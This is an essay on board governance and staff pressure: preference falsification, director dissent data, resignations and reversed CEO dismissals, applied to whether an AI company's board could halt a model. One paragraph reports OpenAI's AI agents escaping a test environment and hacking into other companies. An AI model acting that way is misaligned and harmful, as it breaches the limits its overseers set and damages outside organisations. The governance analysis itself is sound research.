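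Sunstein admires the theory but thinks it identifies one relevant factor rather than laws of social change. He also finds some of the evidence anecdotal. And he doubts that private preferences are always the true ones, since people may say in public what they believe is right and privately want something more selfish. An employee who publicly supports a halt out of conviction might privately hope that the next model will raise the value of their shares, but it would be odd to call their public position false.

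The theory also has difficulty with people who follow others because they think the others know more. In a review of Kuran's book, Rasmusen (1998) describes diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes, and notes that Kuran does not fully fit this behaviour into his three kinds of utility. Some OpenAI employees had never worked closely with Altman. If they signed because colleagues who knew him well had signed, they were not falsifying their preferences.

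Kuran defines a private preference as how someone would vote in a secret ballot, so researchers can look for preference falsification by holding an open vote and a secret one on the same question and comparing the results. Asch made a similar comparison in the variation of his experiment where participants wrote down their answers.

If people don't trust the secrecy of a ballot, researchers can use a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and give one group a list of, say, four harmless statements. The other group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would leave if the board kept its decision". People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

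The estimate is rough. If all 770 employees took part, half in each group, and their answers typically varied by one statement, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. This is accurate enough to tell 60 per cent support from 97 per cent, but not 90 from 97. A list experiment also cannot reveal what any particular person thinks.

Social pressure can also change private opinions over time. Sunstein explains that people who find it distressing to disagree with everyone around them may gradually come to agree. A secret ballot held months after a revolt could therefore record sincere support that did not exist during the revolt.

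These methods can test the theory in general, but nobody is known to have used them at OpenAI in November 2023. Any estimate of how many signatures were sincere therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Staff who would support a slowdown

A public letter can also reveal support for caution. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

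The signers included Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sutskever, who had also signed the 2023 letter. People who fought to bring back a chief executive may still support slowing AI development, so the 2023 revolt is not good evidence that the same staff would resist a halt.

In Kuran's theory, a letter like this can matter just by showing people who else agrees with them. An engineer who privately worried about the pace of development, and thought few colleagues did, now has a list of others who share that worry. If a board later ordered a halt, that engineer might be quicker to defend it.

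But the signers asked for a way to slow everyone down, only if it became necessary, and did not ask their own employers to stop anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. An employee can therefore consistently support a joint slowdown and oppose a halt at their own company.

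Signing the open letter was also unusually safe, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Reputational pressure at these two companies may have encouraged employees to sign, so some signatures could overstate private support. Nobody threatened to resign, and the signers are a small minority of employees at companies as large as Google and Meta.

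Other employees have put pressure on their own companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged the two firms to resist US military demands for looser limits on the use of AI. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused on those terms, so the signers were asking their employers to risk losing that work. Their request is closer to supporting a halt, although turning down one customer's terms costs a company much less than stopping its main product.

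In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. This shows that the company can stop for a time when its chief executive accepts the need, but it provides little evidence about what staff would do if a board imposed a pause that Altman opposed.

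### Directors who hide their doubts from each other

Preference falsification can also happen inside the board, before it makes any decision that staff could oppose. There, it usually accompanies pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately doubt something but each wrongly thinks the others do not.

In the main study, *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (2005), Westphal and Bednar examined why boards often stick with a strategy when their company is doing badly. They surveyed outside directors, who are not also executives, at more than 200 midsized public corporations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reports that directors privately doubted a struggling firm's strategy but kept quiet because they assumed that their colleagues were confident in it. Their silence prevented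 the open debate that might have led the company to change course.

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors keep quiet because they reasonably fear losing a vote. But the directors Westphal and Bednar studied misjudged their colleagues' views, and a board like theirs may already have a majority for acting without knowing it.

The findings come from a survey, not an experiment, so it is harder to be sure that silence caused companies to keep their strategies. Directors who say little may sit on boards where a powerful chief executive would have blocked any change anyway. The study also concerns poor financial performance, which every director can see in the accounts. The leading AI companies are growing fast, and a director who is worried about safety has no similar figure to point to. Pluralistic ignorance could well be worse in that situation, but the study did not test this.

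*Set up for a Fall* used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors from 2001 to 2007. It found that chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. The poor performance could then continue, making them more likely to eventually lose their jobs. Directors who hide their doubts may therefore delay a dismissal and make it more disruptive, when an early objection might have made it unnecessary.

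Independence does not fully solve the problem. Malenko, an economist who has modelled how boards make decisions, points out that even directors with no ties to management "may be reluctant to disagree with the prevailing view".

Threshold models show how doubts can stay completely hidden even when most directors share them. Suppose four directors on a board of six think the chief executive should go, and each would say so once one other director did. Their thresholds are only 1, but nobody speaks because nobody has a threshold of 0. Macy and Evtushenko give the same example for a larger group, whose members all want to act but "wait in frustration for someone to throw the first rock".

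One person's objection can prompt others to voice their doubts, but objecting can be risky. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a group called PEERS, whose members were going along with something unlawful until one of them objected. Several others quickly agreed with her, but the conflict that followed between her and the rest began the decline that ended the group.

OpenAI's four directors did get past the stage of hiding their doubts in 2023. Sutskever may have been right to wait for a board less friendly to Altman, but directors who hide their doubts about a chief executive usually seem friendly too.

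## How often directors dissent, and when they resign instead

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that directors who face a damaging backlash tend to give way. Asch and his successors tested something similar on students, but a few researchers have studied real directors' votes. Dissent, meaning a director's recorded vote or statement against a proposal before the board, is very rare wherever anyone has counted it. This may be because directors are afraid, or because they settle their disagreements before they vote. Some directors who expect to lose an argument also resign instead of voting against their colleagues.

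### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

Boards seldom let outsiders read their minutes. For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, and included what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

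The boards went against the chief executive in only 2.5 per cent of votes, and in most of those cases only partly. In the average company, just 3.3 per cent of votes were not unanimous. Management put forward a single option for 99 per cent of the issues.

In 63 per cent of meetings, though, the board asked for more information, took an initiative of its own or declined to follow the chief executive on at least one issue. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors commonly disagreed during discussions, but those who had argued for the minority view often voted with the majority.

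Two of the boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One told the chief executive to write a new budget. The other board's chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. In a count of votes, the second board looks the same as one that liked the budget all along.

The sample is small and unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and did not need good results to be reappointed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with more money at stake to be more active. The chief executives did not sit on these boards but attended nearly every meeting, which may have discouraged open opposition. The minutes also do not record what directors and chief executives said to each other outside meetings.

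### Recorded votes in China

Most research on dissent uses Chinese data because in 2004 China's securities regulator ordered listed companies to publish how their independent directors voted, including who dissented, on what and why. The United States and other major markets have no such requirement.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, searched companies' annual reports from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals on which at least one independent director had voted against or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority in favour to pass. Only 5.9 per cent of independent directors dissented at all in those years. In about two-thirds of the cases only one independent director dissented, and 92 per cent of the disputed proposals passed.

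A newer and much larger study, *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas* (Malenko, Masulis and Wang, 2026), covers 1.2 million board proposals and 10.8 million individual votes at 3,658 Chinese companies between 2005 and 2018. It includes all directors, not just independent ones.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | Votes that were not unanimous, in the average company | 3.3% |
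| Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | Votes at least partly against the chief executive | 2.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Meetings at which an independent director dissented | 0.6% |
| Malenko and colleagues | Proposals on which any director dissented | 0.56% |
| Malenko and colleagues | Individual votes that dissented | 0.10% |

The last figure is lower partly because a lone dissenter on a board of nine casts only one of the nine votes. Boards rejected 274 of the 1.2 million proposals.

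Chinese companies differ from AI developers in ways that limit the comparison. Many have one dominant owner, often the state, and a common worry is tunnelling, in which that owner takes wealth out of the company through deals with related firms. A director can check such a deal against market prices, but has no similar way to check a chief executive's honesty or a model's safety.

The disclosure rule affects how directors vote, but it is unclear whether it makes dissent more or less common. In a 2013 post about their research on China, Khanna and Ma suggest that the rate of dissent there is a lower bound for other countries, because companies that must publish dissent will try harder to resolve disputes first. But the rule also gives directors a reason to dissent. Jiang and colleagues studied companies that regulators had punished and estimated that dissenting lowered a director's chance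 of a penalty from about 44 to 31 per cent. Dissent was also rare at the Israeli companies, which had no such rule.

### Who dissents, and when

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the results. Directors dissented more if they were younger, had more press coverage or sat on more other boards. Lawyers' odds of dissenting were nearly twice those of directors in miscellaneous professions. Heads of other companies were the least likely to dissent. Directors who shared a home town, university or former employer with the company's leaders also tended to go along with them.

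Chinese rules limit independent directors to two three-year terms. On disputed proposals, directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second, probably because only first-term directors still need management's support for reappointment. Dissenters were reappointed 45 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for their colleagues.

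Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, found that 27 per cent of dissent came in the 60 days before the director or the board's chair left. Such periods make up 4 per cent of an average director's tenure, so dissent was about nine times as frequent then as at other times. Even then, directors gave mild reasons and seldom criticised management openly.

Some directors may have left because of the dispute, which would produce the same pattern even if they had not been waiting for a safe moment to object. But this does not readily explain why the study also found that directors dissented more once the chair who had appointed them was gone. The journal version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* attributes this to reciprocity, meaning that directors support whoever gave them the seat because they feel indebted.

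If directors stay silent mainly out of reciprocity, it matters a great deal who proposes new ones. OpenAI's board argued about this in 2023. A director chosen by a mission guardian would owe the chief executive less, but might be just as reluctant to oppose the guardian.

Fear of penalties can also lead directors to dissent. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after regulators penalised someone in their board network for negligence, and that the effect lasted a long time. Delaware directors have less to fear from the courts, so this reason to dissent is probably weaker for them.

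### What dissent costs

The studies disagree about whether dissent damages a director's career. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 10.7 per cent of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1 per cent of other directors. But over the next three years dissenters gained more seats at other companies than their colleagues did, about one extra seat for every seven dissenters. Both effects were clearest among directors who were not already well known.

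Ma and Khanna found that dissenters became significantly more likely to stop being directors anywhere, a loss they valued at more than a tenth of a year's income. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* also found that vigilant directors lost seats and got no reward in the long run, perhaps because companies prefer directors who do not look too closely. Different data may explain part of the conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who used individual votes and say that Ma and Khanna's study relied on an opinion that a board's independent directors must issue jointly. All three studies suggest that dissent puts the director's current seat at risk, but they disagree about what happens afterwards.

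American directors can also face social penalties. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. When directors had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over its managers, directors on their other boards treated them more coldly, which Westphal and Khanna call social distancing. This distancing was worst for those with low or medium status in the business elite. Directors who had recently experienced it, directly or indirectly, were less likely to support such changes again.

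Social distancing can therefore deter people who have never clashed with their own chief executive. Its effect depends on directors sitting on several boards and caring what other business leaders think of them. Someone whose career is in research or public policy has less to lose, which is a reason to recruit guardians from outside business. But outsiders may have little status in the business elite, so if they join other boards, they could face the most severe distancing.

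Dissent also hurts companies. Jiang and colleagues found that press coverage more than quadrupled in the week of a dissent, share prices fell by an average of 2 to 2.6 per cent, and banks then lent the companies less. Regulators almost always opened an investigation. Ma and Khanna estimated a smaller fall in share prices, of about 1 per cent.

These reactions explain how a director who loses nearly every vote can still have some influence. By dissenting, the director warns investors, lenders and regulators, who can do more about the problem than the director. A director who dissents in private at an AI company gives no such warning. If the board does not publish its votes, managers can outvote the director without outsiders knowing that anyone disagreed.

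### Waiting for colleagues to agree

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, uses a model to suggest why directors who see a problem may still vote with management. In the model, managers can force out a director who criticises them, so directors speak up only when they think enough colleagues will agree.

Suppose a director gains 1 if the board removes a bad chief executive and loses 4 if the attempt fails. If the evidence is weak, the director might see a 40 per cent chance that enough colleagues will agree. The expected value of speaking up is then 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2, so the director stays quiet. If the evidence is so strong that colleagues must have noticed it too, the chance might be 90 per cent. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the director speaks up.

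With these numbers, a director needs to be at least 80 per cent sure of support before dissenting, so most votes will be unanimous. Directors go along with management when the evidence is weak, and nearly all of them turn against management when the evidence is overwhelming. Such a board can remove a chief executive in an obvious crisis, but it is badly suited to a danger that only one or two directors understand. This is a serious weakness for a board that has to judge an AI model before the model causes harm.

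In Warther's model, the fear of a failed attempt is fixed, but directors can reduce it by talking to each other first. Malenko (2010), in *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards*, modelled directors who dislike disagreeing openly. If they interact only when they vote, they make worse decisions, because their votes don't fully reflect what they know. If they can talk beforehand, their wish to avoid an open split gives them a reason to put effort into doing so. OpenAI's four directors sounded each other out privately in 2023 and then acted together. Both models predict mostly unanimous votes, so we cannot tell from a low rate of dissent which one describes real boards better.

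### Afraid, or already agreed?

Directors mostly say they settle matters before the vote. Malenko and colleagues interviewed seven Chinese directors and a corporate lawyer, who all said directors are active before board meetings. They also cite a 2009 study of 14 American companies in which every director interviewed said boards mainly make decisions before they meet. One director described the work as "trying to wire things before you show up to the meeting". But a director who had been afraid to object would have good reason to say the same thing.

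Better evidence comes from a change in Chinese disclosure rules. From 2014, companies listed in Shenzhen had to report shareholder votes in a way that made opposition from shareholders with less than 5 per cent of the shares much easier to see. The requirement was weaker for companies listed in Shanghai. Malenko and colleagues studied what happened to directors appointed by shareholders with just under 5 per cent. These shareholders seldom have more than one seat on a board, so their directors can rarely win a vote.

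After the change, boards in Shenzhen with such directors considered fewer related-party deals, the usual means of tunnelling. The estimates imply that one such director on a board of nine lowered the share of proposals involving these deals by a little under 2 percentage points, from an average of 6.7 per cent. Directors whose backers held just over 5 per cent had no clear effect. Since the two groups of shareholders were otherwise similar, the new rule probably caused the difference.

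The directors had apparently gained bargaining power because the shareholders who backed them could now embarrass management more effectively. Even deals that did not need shareholders' approval became less common, probably because these shareholders could retaliate by opposing something else. That threat was real, because shareholders' support for a deal that did need approval fell by about 19 percentage points after a director representing a larger minority shareholder dissented.

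This is good evidence that directors can influence a company without voting no. But these directors had that influence because managers had something to fear from an open dispute. Directors without such backing may keep quiet for the reasons Ma and Khanna's findings suggest. A low rate of dissent is therefore more reassuring on a board whose members could cause trouble for management. If the board depends on the chief executive for information, new members and reappointment, a low rate is more likely to reflect fear or loyalty.

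Private influence also works better for preventing a proposal than for starting one. The Chinese directors discouraged managers from proposing something, but directors who want to dismiss a chief executive, or halt training that is already under way, have to make the proposal themselves, which they are not used to doing. In a survey of 204 Chinese companies that Jiang and colleagues cite, the chair put 88 per cent of proposals on the agenda, and managers or large shareholders supplied the rest. The Israeli boards took a major initiative on only 3.4 per cent of issues. A board can probably stop a model more easily if the release needs board approval, because the directors then only have to refuse.

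Boards can still remove a chief executive without a public fight. Four of the Israeli companies replaced their chief executives during the year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced a departure that could have passed as voluntary. In one, the directors agreed that the chief executive was not right for the job and said so several times. The chief executive found another post, and the company announced the move with thanks. This took many months, and it worked because the chief executive was willing to leave quietly. A chief executive who had the staff's loyalty and a reason to fight might not be willing to do that.

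Both readings of rare dissent are therefore partly right, and premise 3 holds for many directors before a vote. The evidence that it holds after a vote is much weaker. Most of the dissenters in these studies lost, and the pressure on them came from managers and dominant shareholders. None of the studies follows directors who won a vote and then faced a revolt by employees, as OpenAI's directors did.

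### Exit, voice and loyalty

Directors who cannot get their way can also resign. The standard account of this choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can undermine each other. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad even though customers could switch to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched first. The railway could keep running without their money because the state covered its losses. A board has the same problem if its most worried members leave first and the company can do without them.

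But managers have more reason to listen to a director who might resign. Hirschman thought that American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War had wasted this advantage by staying. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could then discount them. Managers may likewise discount a director who raises safety concerns at every meeting but never does anything more.

American disclosure rules strengthen a director's threat to resign. Since 2004, Item 5.02 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K has required a listed company to report when a director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices. The company must describe what it thinks caused the departure within four business days. It must also publish any letter the director wrote about it, and let the director respond to the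 company's account.

China's rule makes a dissenting vote public while the director is still on the board, whereas under the American rule a director usually has to leave before the company must reveal the disagreement. The American rule also applies only if the disagreement caused the departure and an executive officer knew of the disagreement, so a director who claims to be too busy can leave without explaining anything. The rule did not apply to OpenAI in 2023 because the company's shares did not trade publicly.

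### What a resignation tells outsiders

In *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010), Dewally and Peck studied outside directors who announced their resignations publicly. Some said they were too busy, while others openly criticised the company, which was often already doing badly. In *Boardroom Brawls* (2017), Agrawal and Chen examined disputes that companies disclosed, including arguments over strategy and how the board worked. Such studies miss disputes that directors settled privately and those that they or the company hid behind a polite excuse.

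A director's departure can be a warning even if the director gives no reason. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found that after an independent director left unexpectedly, American companies had worse share performance and profits, and were more likely to correct their accounts or be sued by shareholders.

Losing a good director might itself harm a company, so Fahlenbrach and colleagues also looked at what happened when directors died, since those directors had not chosen to leave. The results suggested that directors who left by surprise had more likely expected the later trouble and left before it, and that their departures did not cause most of it.

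That is more useful to investors than to the company, which loses a director who has noticed a problem when it most needs one. An early version of the paper, listed in Jiang and colleagues' references, had the subtitle "Do they quit when they are most needed?" Directors who leave early may protect their reputations while making the board less able to act.

An unexplained resignation from an AI company's board would also be hard to interpret. The director might have learned that a model was dangerous, objected to the chief executive or foreseen a financial problem. In the American studies, outsiders could judge whether a departure had been a warning by looking for corrected accounts or lawsuits in the following years. If an AI company released a dangerous model, the harm might occur before any such evidence appeared.

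### What it costs the directors who stay

Suppose four directors on a board of seven want to halt a model's release, enough to win the vote four to three. If one of them resigns in protest before the vote, the board splits three to three and the proposal fails, unless the resignation persuades a director on the other side to support the halt.

If the same director instead resigns after the board has ordered the halt, a vote to cancel it would also split three to three, so the halt would stay in force. If another supporter of the halt then resigned, its opponents would outnumber its remaining supporters three to two.

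The effect of a resignation depends largely on who fills the empty seat. In an ordinary Delaware company, the remaining directors can usually appoint a replacement, although a board split three to three may not agree on anyone. If a mission guardian controls the seat, it can appoint someone with the same concerns, so the resignation does less damage. But the new director will need time to learn the facts, and managers may use that time to press ahead.

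A resignation can also weaken the resolve of the directors who remain, as an ally's departure did in Asch's experiments. A director who resigns with a clear public statement may weaken their resolve less than one who leaves quietly, because they can still point to someone who agrees with them.

A threat to resign avoids some of these drawbacks if the director does not have to carry it out. It works best when the publicity would hurt the company and the chief executive believes the director would leave. Several directors who threaten to leave together can cause more alarm than one, but if the chief executive would be glad to replace them all, they are offering to give up their majority.

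Dissenters can also gain strength when directors on the other side leave. Departures from OpenAI's board before November 2023 gave Sutskever the majority he had been waiting for. If he had resigned in frustration before then, and an ally of Altman had taken his seat, the vote to dismiss Altman would probably have tied at three to three.

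## Dismissals and mission decisions that were reversed, and some that held

Directors rarely vote against a chief executive or dismiss one. Between 1970 and 2006, the boards of large American companies fired about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year. Perhaps few deserved to be fired, or replacing them would have cost the company too much. But if directors were mainly protecting themselves, the low rate supports premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that directors tend to give way when resisting would hurt them.

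### What a dismissal costs the directors

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model to separate these explanations. In the model, a board gradually learns its chief executive's ability from profits and other signals, and dismisses the executive once a replacement seems worth the cost. Taylor then estimated how high that cost had to be for the model to match the rate at which real boards fire chief executives. The average board behaved as if a dismissal would cost shareholders at least $200 million, though most of this was not a real cost to them.

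Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports larger figures from Taylor. Boards acted as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion, but severance, recruitment and disruption came to only about $300 million. The other $1 billion represents burdens that fall on directors rather than shareholders, such as the stress of the change or the loss of a friend and ally. The model predicts that boards would fire 13 per cent of chief executives a year if directors did not face these burdens.

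Directors may also fear losing their seats. Hewlett-Packard's board forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, over ethics violations, and the dismissal held. But the next chief executive, with the help of a new chair, asked directors to volunteer to resign, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011).

The $1 billion is an estimate of what remains after Taylor subtracts the real costs, so it also reflects any reason for keeping a chief executive that the model leaves out. The estimate was about zero among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors are better known and worry more about their public reputations. That is mildly encouraging for the leading AI companies, which are very large and closely watched. But the directors in Taylor's data were under public pressure to dismiss executives who were doing badly, whereas OpenAI's were under pressure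 to keep one who was doing well.

The estimate also depends on counting dismissals correctly, which is difficult because companies need not reveal why a chief executive left. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, avoided the problem by asking how many chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done better. In the tenth of companies with the best share performance, 7.7 per cent of chief executives left each year. In the worst tenth, 18.7 per cent did. If 7.7 per cent would have left anyway, the share who left because of bad performance is

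(18.7 − 7.7) / (100 − 7.7) ≈ 12 per cent a year.

One method attributes 38 per cent of chief executive departures across all companies to bad performance, allowing for those who also had another reason to leave in the same year. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best performers, gives 55 per cent. Earlier studies classed only 13 to 21 per cent of departures as forced.

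Jenter and Lewellen deliberately include chief executives who quit on their own, so their figures do not show how often boards acted. If many of the extra departures were dismissals, boards are less timid than Taylor's 2 per cent suggests, and the directors' own costs must be smaller. Pressure on a board often makes a dismissal more likely. Jenter and Lewellen found that the departures they counted became much more common around corporate misconduct, campaigns by activist investors and sales by large shareholders.

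Newer counts of forced departures disagree widely. The data firm exechange scores each departure from 0 to 10 by how strongly the evidence suggests that the board pushed the executive out. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) reports that the scores are spread fairly evenly, so many departures are neither clearly forced nor clearly voluntary. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* counts scores of 8 or more as forced. The recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates found a much lower share of forced departures worldwide, according to People Matters' *Global CEO exits jump 21% above eight-year average as boards reset expectations*. For *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) had people read news reports and company filings on 4,141 departures and code the reason for each.

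| Source | What it counted | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Studies before Jenter and Lewellen | Forced | 13–21% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | Would not have happened if performance had been good | 38–55% |
| Gentry and colleagues | Dismissed for performance or conduct, 2000–2018 | 25% |
| exechange | Push-out score of 8 or more, 2017–2025 | 33% |
| People Matters | Removed by the board, worldwide, 2025 | 9% |

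Most of these dismissals were for poor performance, unlike the one at OpenAI. Gentry and colleagues found 870 dismissals for poor performance and 153 for personal conduct, with the latter averaging about eight a year across some 1,500 companies. Boards seem to judge chief executives mainly on the last three or four years of performance, according to Jenter and Lewellen, which protects anyone running a fast-growing company. In technology, chief executive departures of all kinds fell from 40 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. A consultant quoted in Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* thinks boards were reluctant to change leaders while the industry was changing so quickly.

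### Four dismissals compared

These figures show how often boards dismiss chief executives, but not how often the dismissals last. Four well-known disputes give some idea of what affects whether a board's decision lasts.

In June 2012 the leaders of the University of Virginia's governing board told the president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign. Market Basket, a supermarket chain owned by one New England family, dismissed its president, Arthur T. Demoulas, in June 2014. A different board dismissed him again in 2025. American Apparel, a clothing company, suspended its founder and chief executive, Dov Charney, in June 2014 and dismissed him for good that December.

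| | Virginia, 2012 | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 | American Apparel, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Too slow to make changes | Defying the board, especially over spending | Resisting oversight and planning a work stoppage | Alleged misconduct |
| Successor | Interim president after nine days | Two co-chief executives at once | Existing managers | Finance chief, as interim |
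| The board | Mostly agreed at first, then divided | Split between two sides of the family | United, with the majority owners behind it | United, but most directors soon left |
| Who revolted | Faculty, students, alumni and donors | Staff and customers | Some staff and customers | Some garment workers |
| What they could withhold | Teaching, gifts and goodwill | Deliveries and sales | Deliveries and sales | Labour |
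| Outcome | Reinstated after 16 days | Back after two months | Still out at the end of 2025 | Held |

Virginia's board looks the most like OpenAI's. Its head, Helen Dragas, had collected members' support one at a time, without a full meeting to debate the decision. She later apologised for how the board had handled the matter but defended the decision. The protesters also had a powerful ally in the state's governor, who appointed the board. He told its members to settle the dispute by 26 June or resign, and on that day they voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan. They learned nothing new about her as president from the deadline, so this looks much more like yielding than correcting a mistake.

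After Market Basket's directors dismissed Demoulas in 2014, drivers and warehouse workers stopped deliveries, the shelves emptied and customers shopped elsewhere. The dismissal was reversed because his cousin's side of the family, which held just over half of the shares, sold them to Demoulas and his sisters for more than $1.5 billion, not simply because the directors changed their minds. The revolt worked because it reduced the company's value to its owners every day they held out.

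In 2025 the board put Demoulas on leave, along with several people close to him, and hired lawyers to investigate. It dismissed him for the second time in September, after mediation failed, and asked a Delaware court to confirm that it had acted lawfully. Demoulas denied planning a stoppage, and no walkout on the scale of 2014 followed. His three sisters, who together held a majority of the shares and had backed him in 2014, now supported the board, so the staff had less hope that a strike would lead to a sale. The board had also separated Demoulas from the managers best placed to organise a strike. But 11 years had passed, and some of the staff who walked out in 2014 had presumably left or lost interest, so the board's preparation may not fully explain the difference.

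Charney tried to regain control of American Apparel by buying shares with money from an investment fund, Standard General. The fund then agreed with the company to replace most of the directors and make his future depend on an outside investigation. The new board dismissed him. Workers protested in his favour the following year, but they could not easily threaten to leave because the company was losing money and no rival had offered to hire them all. The dismissal held, but American Apparel filed for bankruptcy in October 2015.

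Having a successor ready was not enough, since Market Basket had two in 2014 and still lost. A specific accusation and an investigation may have helped in the two dismissals that held. The clearest difference is in what the protesters could do. In 2014, for example, Market Basket's staff could stop the business within days. The position taken by those above the board also mattered in all four cases: the governor turned against Virginia's board, one set of Market Basket owners sold and another stood firm, and Standard General did not insist on Charney's return. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had nobody above them who could force them out or back them up. Four cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

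### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

A board can also stand by its decision and still lose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how this happened at the ice cream company. The case resembles a halt more than a dismissal because the directors were trying to stop sales.

The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave some control of the company with an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff.

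For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. The directors say that in 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont, they objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. The only evidence Fried and Reiter cite for this is the directors' complaint in a later lawsuit. If the complaint is accurate, the directors once stopped a business decision privately.

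The public dispute concerned a licensee, Avi Zinger, who had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s and also sold it in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Since about 2014, activists had pressed the board to end sales in those territories. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements, and on 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

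The announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the wishes of the directors, who had authority over the brand's values but did not control the company's website. They told a television network that the promise did not reflect their position. Israeli law forbids companies from selling in some places under Israel's control while refusing to sell in others, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel.

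Opponents of the decision mostly put pressure on Unilever. The US State Department criticised the boycott movement that opponents linked to the decision, and seven Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse it. At least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts these sales at almost $1 billion and the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Zinger sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott, and joined the company's board in July 2022.

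By then Unilever had overridden the directors. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, but not its English trademarks. The directors sued Unilever within days and settled in December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian supplier and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then fought over the payments. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choices, and the directors sued again that November.

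In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, which left only the parent company's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

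Contrary to premise 3, these directors endured years of public attack and went to court twice. Their decision still failed because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to somebody they did not control. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 posed a similar threat, since the work would have continued at a company where the board had no power. A board that halts an AI model could face the same problem if managers or owners can license the model to another company. Even brave directors could not prevent this without a right to block the transfer.

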